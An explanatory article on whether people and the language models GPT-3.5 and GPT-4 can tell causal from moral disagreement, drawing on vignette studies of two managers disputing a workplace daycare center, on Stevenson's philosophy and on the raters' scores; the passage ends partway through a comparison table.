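# Can language models tell moral from causal disagreement between people?

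## What separates a causal disagreement from a moral one?

Two people who disagree about what to do may expect different things to happen, or they may value different things. Suppose two managers argue over whether their company should open a daycare center for employees' children. The manager who opposes the idea may doubt that the center would help parents much. Or she may agree that it would help them a great deal, but object that it is unfair to spend company money on a benefit only for employees with children. She opposes the center in both cases, but good evidence from companies that already have daycare centers might settle whether they help parents, while it would hardly affect the argument about fairness.

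It therefore helps a mediator to know whether a dispute is causal or moral, and researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the systems behind chat programs such as ChatGPT, can tell. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024) tested this in *LLMs as mediators* with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the dispute was moral, both models rated the causal disagreement higher than human raters did, and the moral disagreement lower. Interpreting this result requires a fairly exact idea of how causal and moral disagreements differ.

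### Causal codes, moral codes and the chain of reasons

The same three researchers had already worked out the distinction for human observers in *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023), which studies conflicts inside organizations that arise even when everyone's incentives are aligned. Their basic concept is the "code", a mental link from one kind of concept to another, which experience strengthens or weakens. A causal code is a person's belief about which actions or events lead to which outcomes. A moral code is a person's evaluation of actions or outcomes as desirable or undesirable. The researchers call a difference between two people's causal or moral codes "code misalignment", which is unrelated to AI misalignment.

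The codes join up in what Koçak and colleagues call a chain of reasons. For the manager who wants the daycare center, it runs roughly like this:

> daycare center → relief for parents → a more inclusive company, which is good

The first arrow is a causal code and the second a moral code. Her opponent can reject either. If he thinks that the center would not bring parents relief, the managers' causal codes differ. If he agrees that it would, but sees helping only parents as unfair and therefore the opposite of inclusive, their moral codes differ. The supporter needs both arrows, because someone who is sure that a daycare center would help parents but does not care whether they get help has no reason yet to build one.

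This picture fits people who act for the sake of results, which the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen call a "logic of consequences". It fits less well when people act from a role or a rule. A parents' representative may back any measure meant for parents, whatever its chances of working, because that is what the role requires. Koçak and colleagues mention this case and leave it for later work. People often state moral objections as rules, for example that common money is not for the benefit of a few. The definition of a moral code still covers such an objection, because it allows for evaluations of actions as well as of outcomes, but the objection is then only a judgment of the action and includes no prediction about its results.

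Koçak and colleagues use "moral" broadly, for any evaluation that matters to an organization, including profit. Moral psychologists usually reserve the word for concern about other people and for standards that those who hold them think bind everyone. Two managers might agree on what the center would cost and how much it would reduce absenteeism, but still disagree because one of them cares more about this year's earnings. In this sense their moral codes differ, though neither would call the disagreement moral. The researchers also don't assume that people can convert financial performance and social impact into a common unit, which is partly why they doubt that better incentives would remove every such conflict.

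The word "causal" is somewhat too narrow for one side of this distinction. The abstract of *LLMs as mediators* describes the task as separating beliefs about what is true from what people value, and many beliefs about what is true are not about causes, such as beliefs about how many employees have small children. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) later sorted the premises of an argument into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations, which say what is good, bad or worth having. Anyone who uses only two categories has to group facts and forecasts with causes, and has no obvious place for a dispute about definitions, such as whether a spare room with a hired sitter counts as a daycare center.

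Codes are fuzzy, since one cause may lead to several effects and one outcome may prompt several evaluations. Both managers may believe that a daycare center relieves parents and excludes everyone else. If the way the question comes up leads one manager to think of the relief and the other to think of the exclusion, they will disagree even though their codes are nearly the same. It is then unclear whether any difference in their codes explains the disagreement.

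The other complication is that people's justifications may differ from their motives. Koçak and colleagues do not assume that people can put into words the codes that drive them, or are even conscious of them. Much of a chain of reasons may stay tacit until somebody asks for an explanation, and that explanation may be wrong. A manager who is tired of covering for colleagues with sick children may sincerely talk about legal liability. An observer who has only the conversation can diagnose the dispute that the parties state, but even a skilled reader cannot tell from a few lines of text whether that dispute is also what motivates them.

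Koçak and colleagues point out that a third party may mistake a causal disagreement for a moral one if they have not considered that people might hold different views about what daycare does for parents.

### Stevenson's version

Philosophers had a form of this distinction long before management scholars did. In an essay written in 1941, which opens the collection *Facts and Values*, Charles Stevenson (1963) separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to let the other's stand, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other disfavors or favors less, their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and neither will leave the matter there. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to dine together but want different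 restaurants.

Stevenson uses "attitude" to mean any psychological disposition to be for or against something, so the term is about as broad as "moral code". His term "belief" is broader than "causal code" because it also covers facts such as the date two friends last met.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reports that Michael Ridge finds the requirement that neither party be content to let things stand implausible as a general account of disagreement, because two people can disagree without knowing that the other exists. The entry responds by distinguishing being in a state of disagreement from having a disagreement, and says Stevenson was mostly interested in the latter. Mediators are too, but a program that compares the published views of two strangers can at best find a state of disagreement. What the strangers would say to each other in person might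 be quite different.

Stevenson also noted that people can disagree about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. Suppose that two people disagree about whether most voters will favor a new tax. They hold different beliefs about what the voters want, but both may loathe the tax themselves. In the same way, if the managers in the daycare case argue over whether childless employees would resent the center as unfair, they are disagreeing about a prediction. On the definitions above, this is a difference in causal codes, but a reader who sorted disputes by their wording would mistake it for a moral one, because the conversation would be full of the language of fairness.

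Beliefs and attitudes can vary independently. An older version of the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two medical researchers. If both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a certain treatment would do it, they share an attitude and differ in belief. If they agree about which treatment would cure each of two diseases but disagree about which disease deserves the limited money, they share those beliefs and differ in attitude. They may also differ in both, or in neither.

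Stevenson drew the distinction as part of a larger theory, emotivism, which holds that moral language serves largely to express and influence attitudes, and that moral judgments are not simply statements of fact. Many philosophers reject that theory. Someone who thinks there are moral facts will say that a dispute over fairness is itself a disagreement in belief, about what is really fair. This need not matter much to a mediator, because even a firm believer in moral facts can ask whether the two managers expect the same effects from a daycare center, and treat any remaining disagreement as the moral part of the dispute.

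### Mixed disputes and loaded words

Most arguments contain both kinds of disagreement, which makes the two hard to separate. Stevenson thought this was true of any typical ethical argument, and his main example is a wage dispute. The union thinks the workers ought to be paid more and the company thinks they ought not to be, which is a disagreement in attitude. But they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit.

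In such a case, Stevenson argues, the attitudes dominate in two ways. First, they determine which beliefs are relevant. If the company remarks that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about wages today. Second, they determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor higher wages, the union will stop arguing, even if the two still disagree about the cost of living. If they agree on every fact either has raised but still want different wages, neither will feel that anything is settled.

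But attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal once he believes it will burn him. Similarly, if two people come to agree about the company's finances, they may or may not come to agree about wages. Stevenson held that one usually cannot know which will happen at the start of an argument. If he was right, an observer who diagnoses a mixed dispute only from reading the conversation is partly guessing whether the parties' attitudes would still differ if they shared the same beliefs.

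*Why They Disagree* uses a related idea, the root divergence, which is a conflict between two arguments that would remain if their other conflicts were resolved. Other conflicts are derivative and disappear along with their root. Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to compare arguments from podcast interviews, and one of their pairs shows that a single dispute can have both causal and evaluative roots. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. The researchers report two causal roots between them: whether the gains will be concentrated among a few people, and whether the loss of jobs will correct itself without new policy. They also report two evaluative roots: whether the transition is desirable given the loss of stability, and whether a transition that is good on average justifies government action. It would be odd to single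 out one of the four as the source of the disagreement.

The value side of such a dispute is also easier to miss. In the same interviews, speakers left evaluative premises implicit more often than any other type. An implicit premise is a step that an argument needs but the speaker never states, so a reader has to supply it.

Single words can also combine description and evaluation. Philosophers call terms such as "selfish", "cruel" and "rude" thick because they seem to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that to call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. "Harm" is similar. It can mean a serious setback to somebody's interests, which sounds like a matter of cause and effect. But the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the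 harm principle*, holds that to say an action causes harm is already to say, by the meaning of the words, that it is wrong on the face of it. So if a manager says that the daycare center would harm employees without children, one rater may reasonably note a claim about consequences and another a moral complaint. Similarly, to call something "unfair" is to describe who gets what and to condemn it.

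Philosophers dispute whether a word's description can be separated from its evaluation. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, so a plain description already carries a condemnation. Her critics point to words whose values many people reject. Someone can agree that something is an overt sexual display and decline to condemn it as lewd, so in that case the description and the verdict seem separable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell argued the opposite. He held that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative outlook behind such a word could not learn to apply it to the right cases, so no neutral description will pick out exactly what the word picks out.

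McDowell may well be right about the concepts, in which case we shouldn't expect a sentence containing "unfair" to divide neatly into a causal half and a moral half, but the two kinds of disagreement could still be distinct. A mediator can usually find out whether these two managers expect the same things to happen without using the contested word, by asking whether the center would take money from other benefits and how many people would use it. If they give the same answers and one still says "unfair", they disagree in their evaluation. An observer who has only a transcript cannot ask these questions and has to infer the answers from what the managers happened to say.

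### What a diagnosis is, and how one tests it

Diagnosing a disagreement as causal or moral does not require judging who is right. The diagnosis does not establish whether the daycare center would help parents or whether it would be fair, and a disagreement can be causal even if one manager's causal belief is plainly false. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues accordingly do not try to judge whether the arguments they analyze are sound. The diagnosis itself can still be correct or incorrect. In Stevenson's terms, the belief that two people disagree about values is a belief about their attitudes, and it can be correct even if nothing could show which of them has the better values.

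The task also differs from deciding what caused an event or who is to blame for it, although research on those questions also uses the labels "causal" and "moral". In *MoCa*, an early example, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models short stories and asked whether a person or thing had caused the outcome, or whether someone's action was morally permissible. A model can make these judgments well but be bad at working out why two other people judge differently.

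Researchers have mostly tested diagnosis with vignettes, which are short invented scenarios written in two or more versions that match except for the feature under study. They randomly assign each reader one version, so a difference in the average answers must come from the difference in the text or from chance. In the daycare conversation, the managers argue from consequences in the causal condition and from obligation and fairness in the moral condition. Vignettes are useful because researchers know which disagreement they meant to write, whereas a real quarrel has no correct answer given in advance. But the managers are invented and have no thoughts beyond their few lines, so the true source of their dispute can only be the one the writers had in mind.

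After the conversation, readers rate statements such as "They disagree because they have conflicting values" on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Koçak and colleagues average the answers about consequences into a causal score and the answers about values into a moral score, with higher numbers meaning more perceived disagreement of that kind. Because the scores are separate, a reader can give both a 4 or both a 2, which suits mixed disputes. The scores are also a matter of degree, so a reader in the moral condition who gives a causal score of 3, the midpoint, has not made an outright mistake. If that reader's moral score is 4, they still see the dispute as more moral than causal, as the writers intended.

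## How well do people tell the two apart?

In Study 1 of *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak and colleagues first had 95 Americans rate the daycare conversation. They recruited them through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Of the 107 people who started, seven left before the end, and the researchers excluded five more who failed a question about what they had just read. They wanted to develop the rating items and check whether ordinary readers could use them to separate causal from moral disagreement. They later repeated the study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the human answers as a benchmark.

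### The conversation and the scales

All participants first read that two human resources managers at a mid-sized company, Wilson and Smith, are discussing an employee suggestion to open a daycare center at work. Wilson says the company should open one, and Smith calls this "a bad idea". The two versions differ only after this point, where each manager speaks just once more.

In the causal condition, Wilson says that a daycare center might reduce absenteeism and so help the company's bottom line. Smith replies that it would expose the company to legal liability. In the moral condition, Wilson calls the center "the right thing to do", since the company describes itself as a family and should act like one. Smith does not think it is fair to spend company funds on a project that will benefit only some employees. These short exchanges give a rater very little information.

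Participants first explained in their own words why the managers disagreed and what the root cause was. They saw the rating items only afterwards, so the items could not have influenced their explanations. Each participant rated two sets of items. The distal scale uses abstract wording that would suit almost any dispute, such as "They disagree about the consequences of their respective proposed actions." The proximate scale refers to the specific issue. In one of its causal items, the managers "expect different consequences to follow from a company-owned day care center", and in one of its moral items, they disagree about whether it is "morally acceptable" for a company to offer daycare to its employees' children.

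The researchers checked whether the items measured two separate things. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers cluster as a questionnaire's designers intended, and the answers did fall into a causal and a moral cluster. On the distal scale, the items within each cluster also agreed well with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.820 for the causal items and 0.872 for the moral ones. Koçak and colleagues report a further validation with an independent sample in an appendix. These results are good evidence that the items are consistent, but they do not show whether the raters were right, because alpha could be just as high if everyone misread the conversation in the same way.

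### What the raters saw

On the distal scale, people who read the causal version gave an average causal score of 4.08 out of 5 and a moral score of 2.15. People who read the moral version gave a causal score of 3.26 and a moral score of 3.54. The causal score was 0.82 points higher when the managers argued from consequences, and the moral score was 1.39 points higher when they argued from obligation and fairness. Koçak and colleagues report that differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, and conclude that people can reliably distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

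One of the printed figures behind this conclusion is wrong. The article reports t(93) = −0.790 for the difference in moral scores, which would mean that chance could easily explain the difference (p would be about 0.43). But t is about −7.9 when calculated from the article's means, standard deviations (0.77 and 0.89) and group sizes (39 for the causal version and 56 for the moral one, worked out from other details in the article). The decimal point is presumably misplaced, and the conclusion stands.

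The results within each condition are less clear. Readers of the causal version rated the dispute as far more causal than moral, with a gap of 1.93 points. Readers of the moral version rated it as more moral than causal by only 0.28 points, a difference the researchers call "only marginally significant" (p = 0.092). The printed statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a modest lead for the moral score or none.

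Individual raters must also have differed a good deal, and the same statistics allow a rough estimate of how much. If the gaps between each person's two scores followed a normal curve, about two in five readers of the moral version gave a higher causal score than moral score, while only about one in forty readers of the causal version gave a higher moral score. Ratings on a five-point scale are never quite normal, but the contrast between the two versions is too large to depend on that assumption.

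Koçak and colleagues call the high causal score in the moral condition spillover, meaning that raters attribute a disagreement partly to a source that the conversation was not written to show. The spillover ran mostly in one direction. When the managers argued from consequences, raters on average rejected the idea that the managers' values conflicted (2.15, well below the midpoint of 3). Raters leaned slightly toward saying that the managers disagreed about consequences even when the managers argued from obligation and fairness.

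The proximate scale gave the same pattern of results, according to the researchers' appendix, so the human result doesn't depend on the abstract wording of the distal items. GPT-4's ratings, however, differed most from human ratings on the proximate scale.

The 95 participants were mostly left-leaning and childless. Seventy placed themselves to the left of moderate on an eleven-point scale, 20 of them at the leftmost point, while 12 were moderate and 13 leaned right. Seventy-four had no children, and none of the parents had daycare on their employer's premises. The average age was about 33. It is hard to say how this affected the ratings. Childless readers might find Smith's complaint about fairness more compelling than parents would, but they would not necessarily see less causal disagreement. The sample's makeup cannot explain why the two groups of readers answered differently, because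 the researchers assigned the versions at random. It could well affect the level of the scores, however. The 3.26 average in the moral condition came from 56 mostly young and left-leaning Americans, and a different group might have rated the same conversation somewhat higher or lower.

### What people assume when they know nothing

People may see a dispute over consequences in a conversation about fairness partly because they assume one before reading any of the argument. Koçak and colleagues found evidence of this in a second experiment, Study 2b, with 475 American participants. They designed it mainly to study how hard different conflicts seem to resolve, but one condition bears directly on how people diagnose a disagreement.

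Participants in this experiment read short descriptions of what two managers privately thought, so they didn't have to infer the managers' views from a conversation. Each participant read one description about a daycare center and one about a technology for cutting carbon emissions below the legal limit. In one version of the daycare description, the managers agreed that daycare would relieve parents but differed on whether the company had a moral duty to help them. In another, both accepted this duty but differed on whether daycare would relieve parents. In two other versions, they differed on both points or on neither. In the "no information" condition, participants read only that the daycare managers "had differing views". All participants then filled in the distal scale from Study 1.

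Participants in the "no information" condition blamed causal beliefs more than moral codes. Across both topics, their average causal score was 3.94 and their average moral score was 3.50. The causal score was also higher for each topic separately, and when the researchers looked only at the first description each participant read, so an earlier description cannot have produced the result. The researchers had thought that people without information might blame moral codes, because scholars of conflict write more about values than about causal beliefs, and laypeople may think of conflicting interests first when cooperation fails.

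For the daycare center alone, the scores were 4.06 and 3.43. The scores from Study 1 are a useful comparison because that study used the same scale for the same topic.

| What the raters read about the daycare dispute | Causal score | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, causal condition (39 raters) | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| Only that the managers had differing views (95 raters) | 4.06 | 3.43 |
| Conversation, moral condition (56 raters) | 3.26 | 3.54 |

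People who knew nothing about the managers' reasons gave almost the same causal score as people who had just read the managers arguing about absenteeism and liability. Apparently people already assumed a causal disagreement, and the main effect of the causal conversation was to lower the moral score by more than a point. Similarly, the moral score after the moral conversation was hardly higher than the score with no information, and the main difference was a lower causal score. The two studies had different participants and different introductions, so a gap of a tenth of a point is not meaningful. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that the causal score of 3.26 in the moral condition largely reflects a prior assumption that two lines about family and fairness had weakened but not removed.

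Stating the moral disagreement outright raised the moral score much more than the conversation did. In Study 2b, participants who read that the daycare managers held different views of the company's moral duty gave a moral score of 4.05, whether or not the managers also differed about the effects. But participants who read that the managers disagreed about whether daycare would bring relief gave a causal score of 3.95, not significantly different from the 4.06 in the "no information" condition.

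Koçak and colleagues suggest another explanation for the causal assumption, which is that the causal items may have sounded more practical, or more relevant to an office, than the moral ones. Against this, they point to the participants who read that the managers agreed about everything. That group also gave a slightly higher causal score (1.70) than moral score (1.57), although the researchers think the relevance of the items should not have mattered there. This reply is not very convincing. The gap of 0.13 points is much smaller than the 0.44 in the "no information" condition, and if the causal items are easier to agree with in general, both gaps could come from the wording. It is easier to accept that two managers who want different things disagree about the consequences of their proposals than to accept the stronger claim that their values conflict.

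If the causal items are easier to accept, this also affects Study 1, where the moral score's 0.28-point lead over the causal score in the moral condition would understate how moral the dispute looked to the raters. Comparing the same score across the two conditions is safer, because whatever makes an item easy to accept is present in both.

The assumption also varies with the topic. Without information, people gave a higher causal score for the daycare center (4.06) than for the emissions technology (3.83), while the moral scores did not differ significantly. Koçak and colleagues do not think the tendency to infer causal disagreement is universal. They mention the dispute over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which in some countries stayed a debate about whether masks prevent contagion and in others became a conflict between personal freedom and concern for the public. An observer in one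 of the latter countries might well assume moral disagreement by default.

### Spillover when people are told the source

Some spillover remained even when the description of the managers' views left little to infer. Participants who read that the managers agreed that daycare would relieve parents, and disagreed only about the moral duty, gave a causal score of 2.70, compared with 1.71 for those who read that the managers agreed on both points. For the emissions technology, the corresponding scores were 3.03 and 1.55.

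Moral scores also rose when only the causal codes differed. They were 2.39 for the daycare center, up from 1.55 when the managers agreed on both points, and 2.18 for the technology, up from 1.45. So either kind of disagreement led people to see more of the other. For both topics, though, a moral difference raised the causal score by more than a causal difference raised the moral score.

Koçak and colleagues suggest that this may be a kind of halo effect, in which a judgment about one quality of a person influences judgments about other qualities. Here, two people's disagreement in one respect would make them seem to disagree in others. They also consider whether people hold everyday theories about how beliefs and values go together. The researchers did not test either explanation.

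A third possibility is that the raters were reasoning sensibly. In the description, the managers agreed about one effect of the daycare center, relief for parents. They could still have disagreed about its cost or about whether it would help the company recruit. Someone who suspects such a disagreement is filling a gap in the story with a plausible guess, not confusing consequences with values, but the scale counts the guess as spillover. The same could be true of the moral scores, because two managers who share a sense of duty toward parents may still disagree about what is fair to everyone else.

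People also distinguished the two when they weren't answering rating items. In an earlier version of the second experiment, the researchers asked 463 participants how to settle the conflict and analyzed the themes in their suggestions. Participants mentioned research or statistical data only when the managers differed in their causal codes alone.

### When the rater is a party to the dispute

The participants in these experiments judged fictional strangers on a topic in which few participants had a stake. Psychologists and political scientists have more often studied people who take sides, and the errors they report tend to be in the opposite direction. Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006), in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, found that partisans exaggerate how much their opinions differ from their adversaries'. Partisans saw the most disagreement over the values most central to their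 own ideology, and much less over the values central to the other side's. When they assumed disagreement over values that mattered to them personally, they also misjudged what their adversaries thought. Researchers writing in Scientific American describe a similar pattern in American politics, where people commonly and falsely believe that the opposing party lacks genuine moral values.

Outside observers of a workplace dispute, like those in the daycare studies, may lean toward causal explanations of disagreement, while partisans in a political dispute seem to see too much moral conflict. We therefore can't conclude from the daycare studies that people in general favor causal explanations. The two cases differ both in topic and in whether the rater has a side, and we can't tell from these findings which difference matters more. Koçak and colleagues suspect that distance plays a part, because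 third parties can more easily set aside the "hot" emotions of a conflict and so may attribute more of it to causal codes than the people involved would.

People's own categories may not match the researchers' either. *Why do scientists disagree?* (2019) used a scale of 17 possible reasons to examine how laypeople explain disputes among scientists. The reasons fell into three groups: the research process and the scientists' competence, the scientists' interests and values, and the complexity and uncertainty of the subject. Laypeople thus seem to treat self-interest and values as closely related explanations, and to divide what Koçak and colleagues would count as the factual side of a dispute into at least two parts. A reader of the daycare conversation might suspect that Smith has no children and resents paying for other people's. The causal and moral scales don't measure that suspicion separately,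 and it would most likely raise the moral score.

Research on real political disputes also has an advantage over vignettes, because real people have beliefs and values that researchers can measure. In *Disagreements About Threats to Electoral Integrity*, Huber, Cho and colleagues measured them for concerns about American elections, using surveys and survey experiments with 14,700 participants during the 2020 and 2024 campaigns. They asked separately how often participants thought each of three errors happened and how serious they thought it was. The errors were fraudulent ballots being counted, legitimate ballots not being counted, and votes never being cast.

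Two voters who disagree about ballot security may differ on how common fraud is, or only on whether a fraudulent ballot is as bad as a lost one. A researcher can tell which by measuring the factual belief and the moral judgment separately, without relying on how the voters talk about the dispute. To learn whether an onlooker could tell, the researcher would also have to ask the onlooker to guess and compare the guess with the voters' answers.

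Noray, Noray and Zhu (2026), in *Political Polarization*, have registered an experiment that includes this second step. They plan to ask 2,000 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, whether they agree with statements of the values behind various policies, then have them predict the other party's answers. The gap between the predictions and the real answers will show how far each side misjudges the other's values. The researchers will also tell half of the participants the true answers, to test whether the correction makes them warmer toward their opponents. The registry entry, from June 2026, reports no results.

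## How did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diagnose the same conversation?

In *LLMs as mediators* (posted in December 2024 and published in the *ACM Journal on Computing and Sustainable Societies* in March 2026), Koçak and colleagues repeated the daycare study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. They tested whether the models could tell causal from moral disagreement, and whether either kind was especially hard for a model to diagnose. Both models could tell the two apart, but in the moral condition they diagnosed more causal and less moral disagreement than people did. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear how serious they were.

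### Telling the two conditions apart

To fill in the scales sensibly, a rater has to recognize that an item about conflicting values and an item about what is morally acceptable measure much the same thing, while an item about expected consequences measures something else. Koçak and colleagues report that both models drew this distinction much as people do. A good diagnosis requires the distinction, but a rater can draw it correctly and still misdiagnose a particular conversation.

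The models could also apply the distinction, in that they reliably told moral from causal disagreement. In the human study, the same conclusion came from comparing each score across the two conditions. A rater who saw no difference between the conversations would have failed both comparisons.

However, the daycare conversation is a fairly easy test of this ability. The two versions share no arguments after the opening lines, so a rater could tell them apart mostly by words such as "liability" and "fair", without working out what either manager believed or valued. A prediction phrased in moral language would mislead such a rater, but the daycare test contains none, so it cannot show whether a rater follows the argument or only responds to such words.

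The word "reliably" also means something different for a model. When 95 people rate a conversation, a statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. A model is more like a single rater whom researchers can ask the same question as often as they like. Its answers to that question vary only because the software chooses words partly at random. With enough repetitions, even a tiny average difference between the conditions will be significant, so the size of the difference is a better measure of a model's ability than statistical significance is.

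### The gap in the moral condition

Using the human ratings as the standard, Koçak and colleagues describe the models as overestimating causal disagreement and underestimating moral disagreement in the moral condition. This is compatible with the finding that the models could tell the conditions apart, which only requires giving the moral conversation a higher moral score and a lower causal score than the causal conversation. Matching the human ratings also requires getting the level of each score right.

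A rater can tell the two conditions apart and still judge the moral conversation differently from people. For example, an imaginary rater, whose scores are invented and don't come from either model, gives the causal conversation a causal score of 4.1 and a moral score of 2.2, almost exactly as people did. It gives the moral conversation, in which the managers argue about fairness, a causal score of 3.7 and a moral score of 3.1. It has told the conditions apart, because its causal score is lower and its moral score is higher for the moral conversation. But people gave that conversation a causal score of 3.26 and a moral score of 3.54. The imaginary rater therefore sees more causal disagreement and less moral disagreement than people did. It treats the argument about fairness as mainly about consequences, whereas people on average saw it as slightly more moral than causal.

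It matters a great deal to a mediator whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also reversed the order in this way. The direction in which their ratings differed from people's doesn't settle this, because people's moral score was only 0.28 points higher than their causal score. The version of the distal scale in Koçak and colleagues' second human study has four causal items and four moral items, so moving one answer by one step changes a score by 0.25 points. A model that was one step higher than people on a single causal item and one step lower on a single moral item would already rate the dispute as more causal than moral. A model whose ratings differed from people's by less than this might keep the human order. The reported tendency fits both cases, and it also fits a model that rated the conversation as having hardly any moral disagreement. Whatever the order, both models showed the same kind of spillover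 as human raters, but more of it.

The researchers report the tendency toward causal explanations for the moral condition, which suggests, in answer to their second question, that moral disagreement was harder for the models to diagnose. This may be right, but the causal condition also left less room for the tendency to show. On the distal scale, people's causal score in the causal condition was 4.08 out of 5, so a model could exceed it by at most 0.92 points, compared with 1.74 in the moral condition. Their moral score in the causal condition was 2.15 on a scale that starts at 1, so a model could fall below it by at most 1.15 points, compared with 2.54 in the moral condition. A model that favored causal explanations for every dispute might therefore score much like people in the causal condition and differ noticeably only in the moral one.

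### Two models and two scales

Koçak and colleagues found that GPT-4's tendency was especially pronounced on the proximate scale, where the items name the daycare center. People's ratings showed the same pattern on both scales, so concrete wording does not push every rater toward causal explanations. Its effect on GPT-4 is less clear. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's could be wider on the proximate scale because GPT-4's ratings changed, people's changed, or both did. People's average ratings could differ between the scales even though the pattern was the same.

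To agree with the proximate items, a rater must accept something more specific. In the moral condition, Smith objects to spending company funds on only some employees, but never says that it would be morally unacceptable for a company to offer daycare, which is the wording of one moral item.

GPT-4 differed most from people on questions about the specific issue, which are the kind a mediator is most likely to ask. Someone helping the two managers would more naturally ask whether they expect different things from a daycare center than whether they disagree about consequences in the abstract. One invented conversation cannot show whether GPT-4 would differ from people in the same way in real disputes.

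GPT-3.5 did worse than both GPT-4 and people on both scales, even though GPT-4's tendency to see causal disagreement in the moral conversation was strongest on the proximate scale. There are at least two possible explanations. "Strongest" may only compare GPT-4's own results, so that its gap from people was wider on the proximate scale than on the distal one, while GPT-3.5's gap was at least as wide as GPT-4's on both. Or GPT-3.5 may have been worse in some other way, such as separating the two conditions less sharply. In that case, GPT-4 could have been better at the task overall but further from people than GPT-3.5 in how much causal disagreement it saw in the moral conversation.

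On either reading, GPT-4 still had the tendency despite being the stronger model. Two models are too few to establish whether the tendency grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

### How the researchers summed up the result

Koçak and colleagues present the study as a first test of whether language models could help mediate conflicts by diagnosing their roots, a modest claim that the results support. They sounded more confident a year later, writing in the first version of *Why They Disagree* (December 2025) that state-of-the-art models can diagnose the source of a conflict from a vignette "nearly as well as humans do", though the models tend to attribute too much to causal codes. They cite their 2023 study for this, but it tested only people, so they presumably mean the later test of the two models.

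The phrase "nearly as well" suits GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5, and it is hard to assess without knowing how large the gaps were. Calling the models state of the art was also out of date by the end of 2025. The summary mentions that the models rated causal disagreement too high, but not that they rated moral disagreement lower than people did. Because the two scores are separate, a model could have rated causal disagreement too high while matching people on moral disagreement.

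### Superseded models and the missing rerun

The original ratings are now hard to check on the same models. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, the company announced in April 2026 that it would shut down the standard versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on October 23, 2026, and recommended models from the GPT-5.6 family as substitutes. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model among its upcoming shutdowns, which fits with the shutdown having gone ahead. Each name also covered several versions released at different times, and a result for one version of GPT-4 may not hold for another. The study is best read as a record of how two early chat models rated one short conversation.

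A search found no rerun of the daycare test on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The test would be easy to repeat because Koçak and colleagues published both versions of the conversation in full in 2023. But a newer model may well have been trained on their article, including the average human scores, and could then come close to those scores partly from memory. A rerun would be more convincing if it added new conversations that human raters had also judged.

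The closest recent task found is one in *ZenGen* (2026) where a model has to diagnose the root causes of a conflict. But the task uses different categories, including organizational psychologist Karen Jehn's division into task conflict (differing views about the content of the work), process conflict (differing views about how the group should carry it out), and relationship conflict (tension and animosity between people).

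As Koçak and colleagues explain in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, these categories can't stand in for causal and moral disagreement. Suppose a team disagrees about whether a new program would make employees feel more included. That is a causal disagreement, and on Jehn's scheme it would most likely count as task conflict. Now suppose everyone agrees about what the program would do, but some think the company should aim for employees to feel included and others think it should aim for a more diverse workforce. That is a moral disagreement, but it would most likely count as task conflict too, because the category also covers disagreements about a team's goals. A model could therefore label both disputes correctly without distinguishing causal from moral disagreement, which is what the daycare test measures.

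## What can a comparison with human raters show?

Koçak and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimate causal disagreement, meaning that the models rate it higher than people did on average for the same conversation. A model can differ from that average in more than one way, and which way it differs matters to anyone who wants to use its diagnoses. The average may also be the wrong standard, because raters can misread the managers or notice something in the conversation that its writers did not intend.

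### Level gap, discrimination and lean

The level gap compares a model with people on one scale in one condition:

> level gap = model's mean score − human mean score

A positive level gap on the causal scale, called causal over-attribution, means that a model rates the causal part of a disagreement higher than human raters do.

Discrimination measures how far a rater's score moves between the two conditions, in the direction it ought to move:

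> discrimination (causal scale) = causal score in the causal condition − causal score in the moral condition
>
> discrimination (moral scale) = moral score in the moral condition − moral score in the causal condition

Lean compares a rater's two scores for the same conversation:

> lean = causal score − moral score

People's discrimination was 0.82 on the causal scale and 1.39 on the moral scale. Their lean was +1.93 in the causal condition and −0.28 in the moral condition, so the midpoint between them is about +0.83. The midpoint would be zero for someone who leaned as far toward the moral side in one condition as toward the causal side in the other.

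This makes zero a poor dividing line. Suppose someone used a person's lean to guess which version of the conversation that person had read. If leans follow a normal curve, a cutoff at zero would misclassify about 41% of the moral version's readers and 2% of the causal version's, while a cutoff at +0.83 would misclassify about 18% and 13%. A model with a lean of +0.3 for the moral conversation has rated it as slightly more causal than moral, but this is much closer to how people rated the moral version than to how they rated the causal one.

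The next table compares people with two hypothetical models, whose scores are invented. The "shifted" model has the same average scores as people, except that every causal score is half a point higher. The "flattened" model is the imaginary rater described earlier, which nearly matches people in the causal condition but differs from them in the moral condition.

| | People | Shifted model (invented) | Flattened model (invented) |
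|---|---|---|---|
| Causal condition: causal score | 4.08 | 4.58 | 4.1 |
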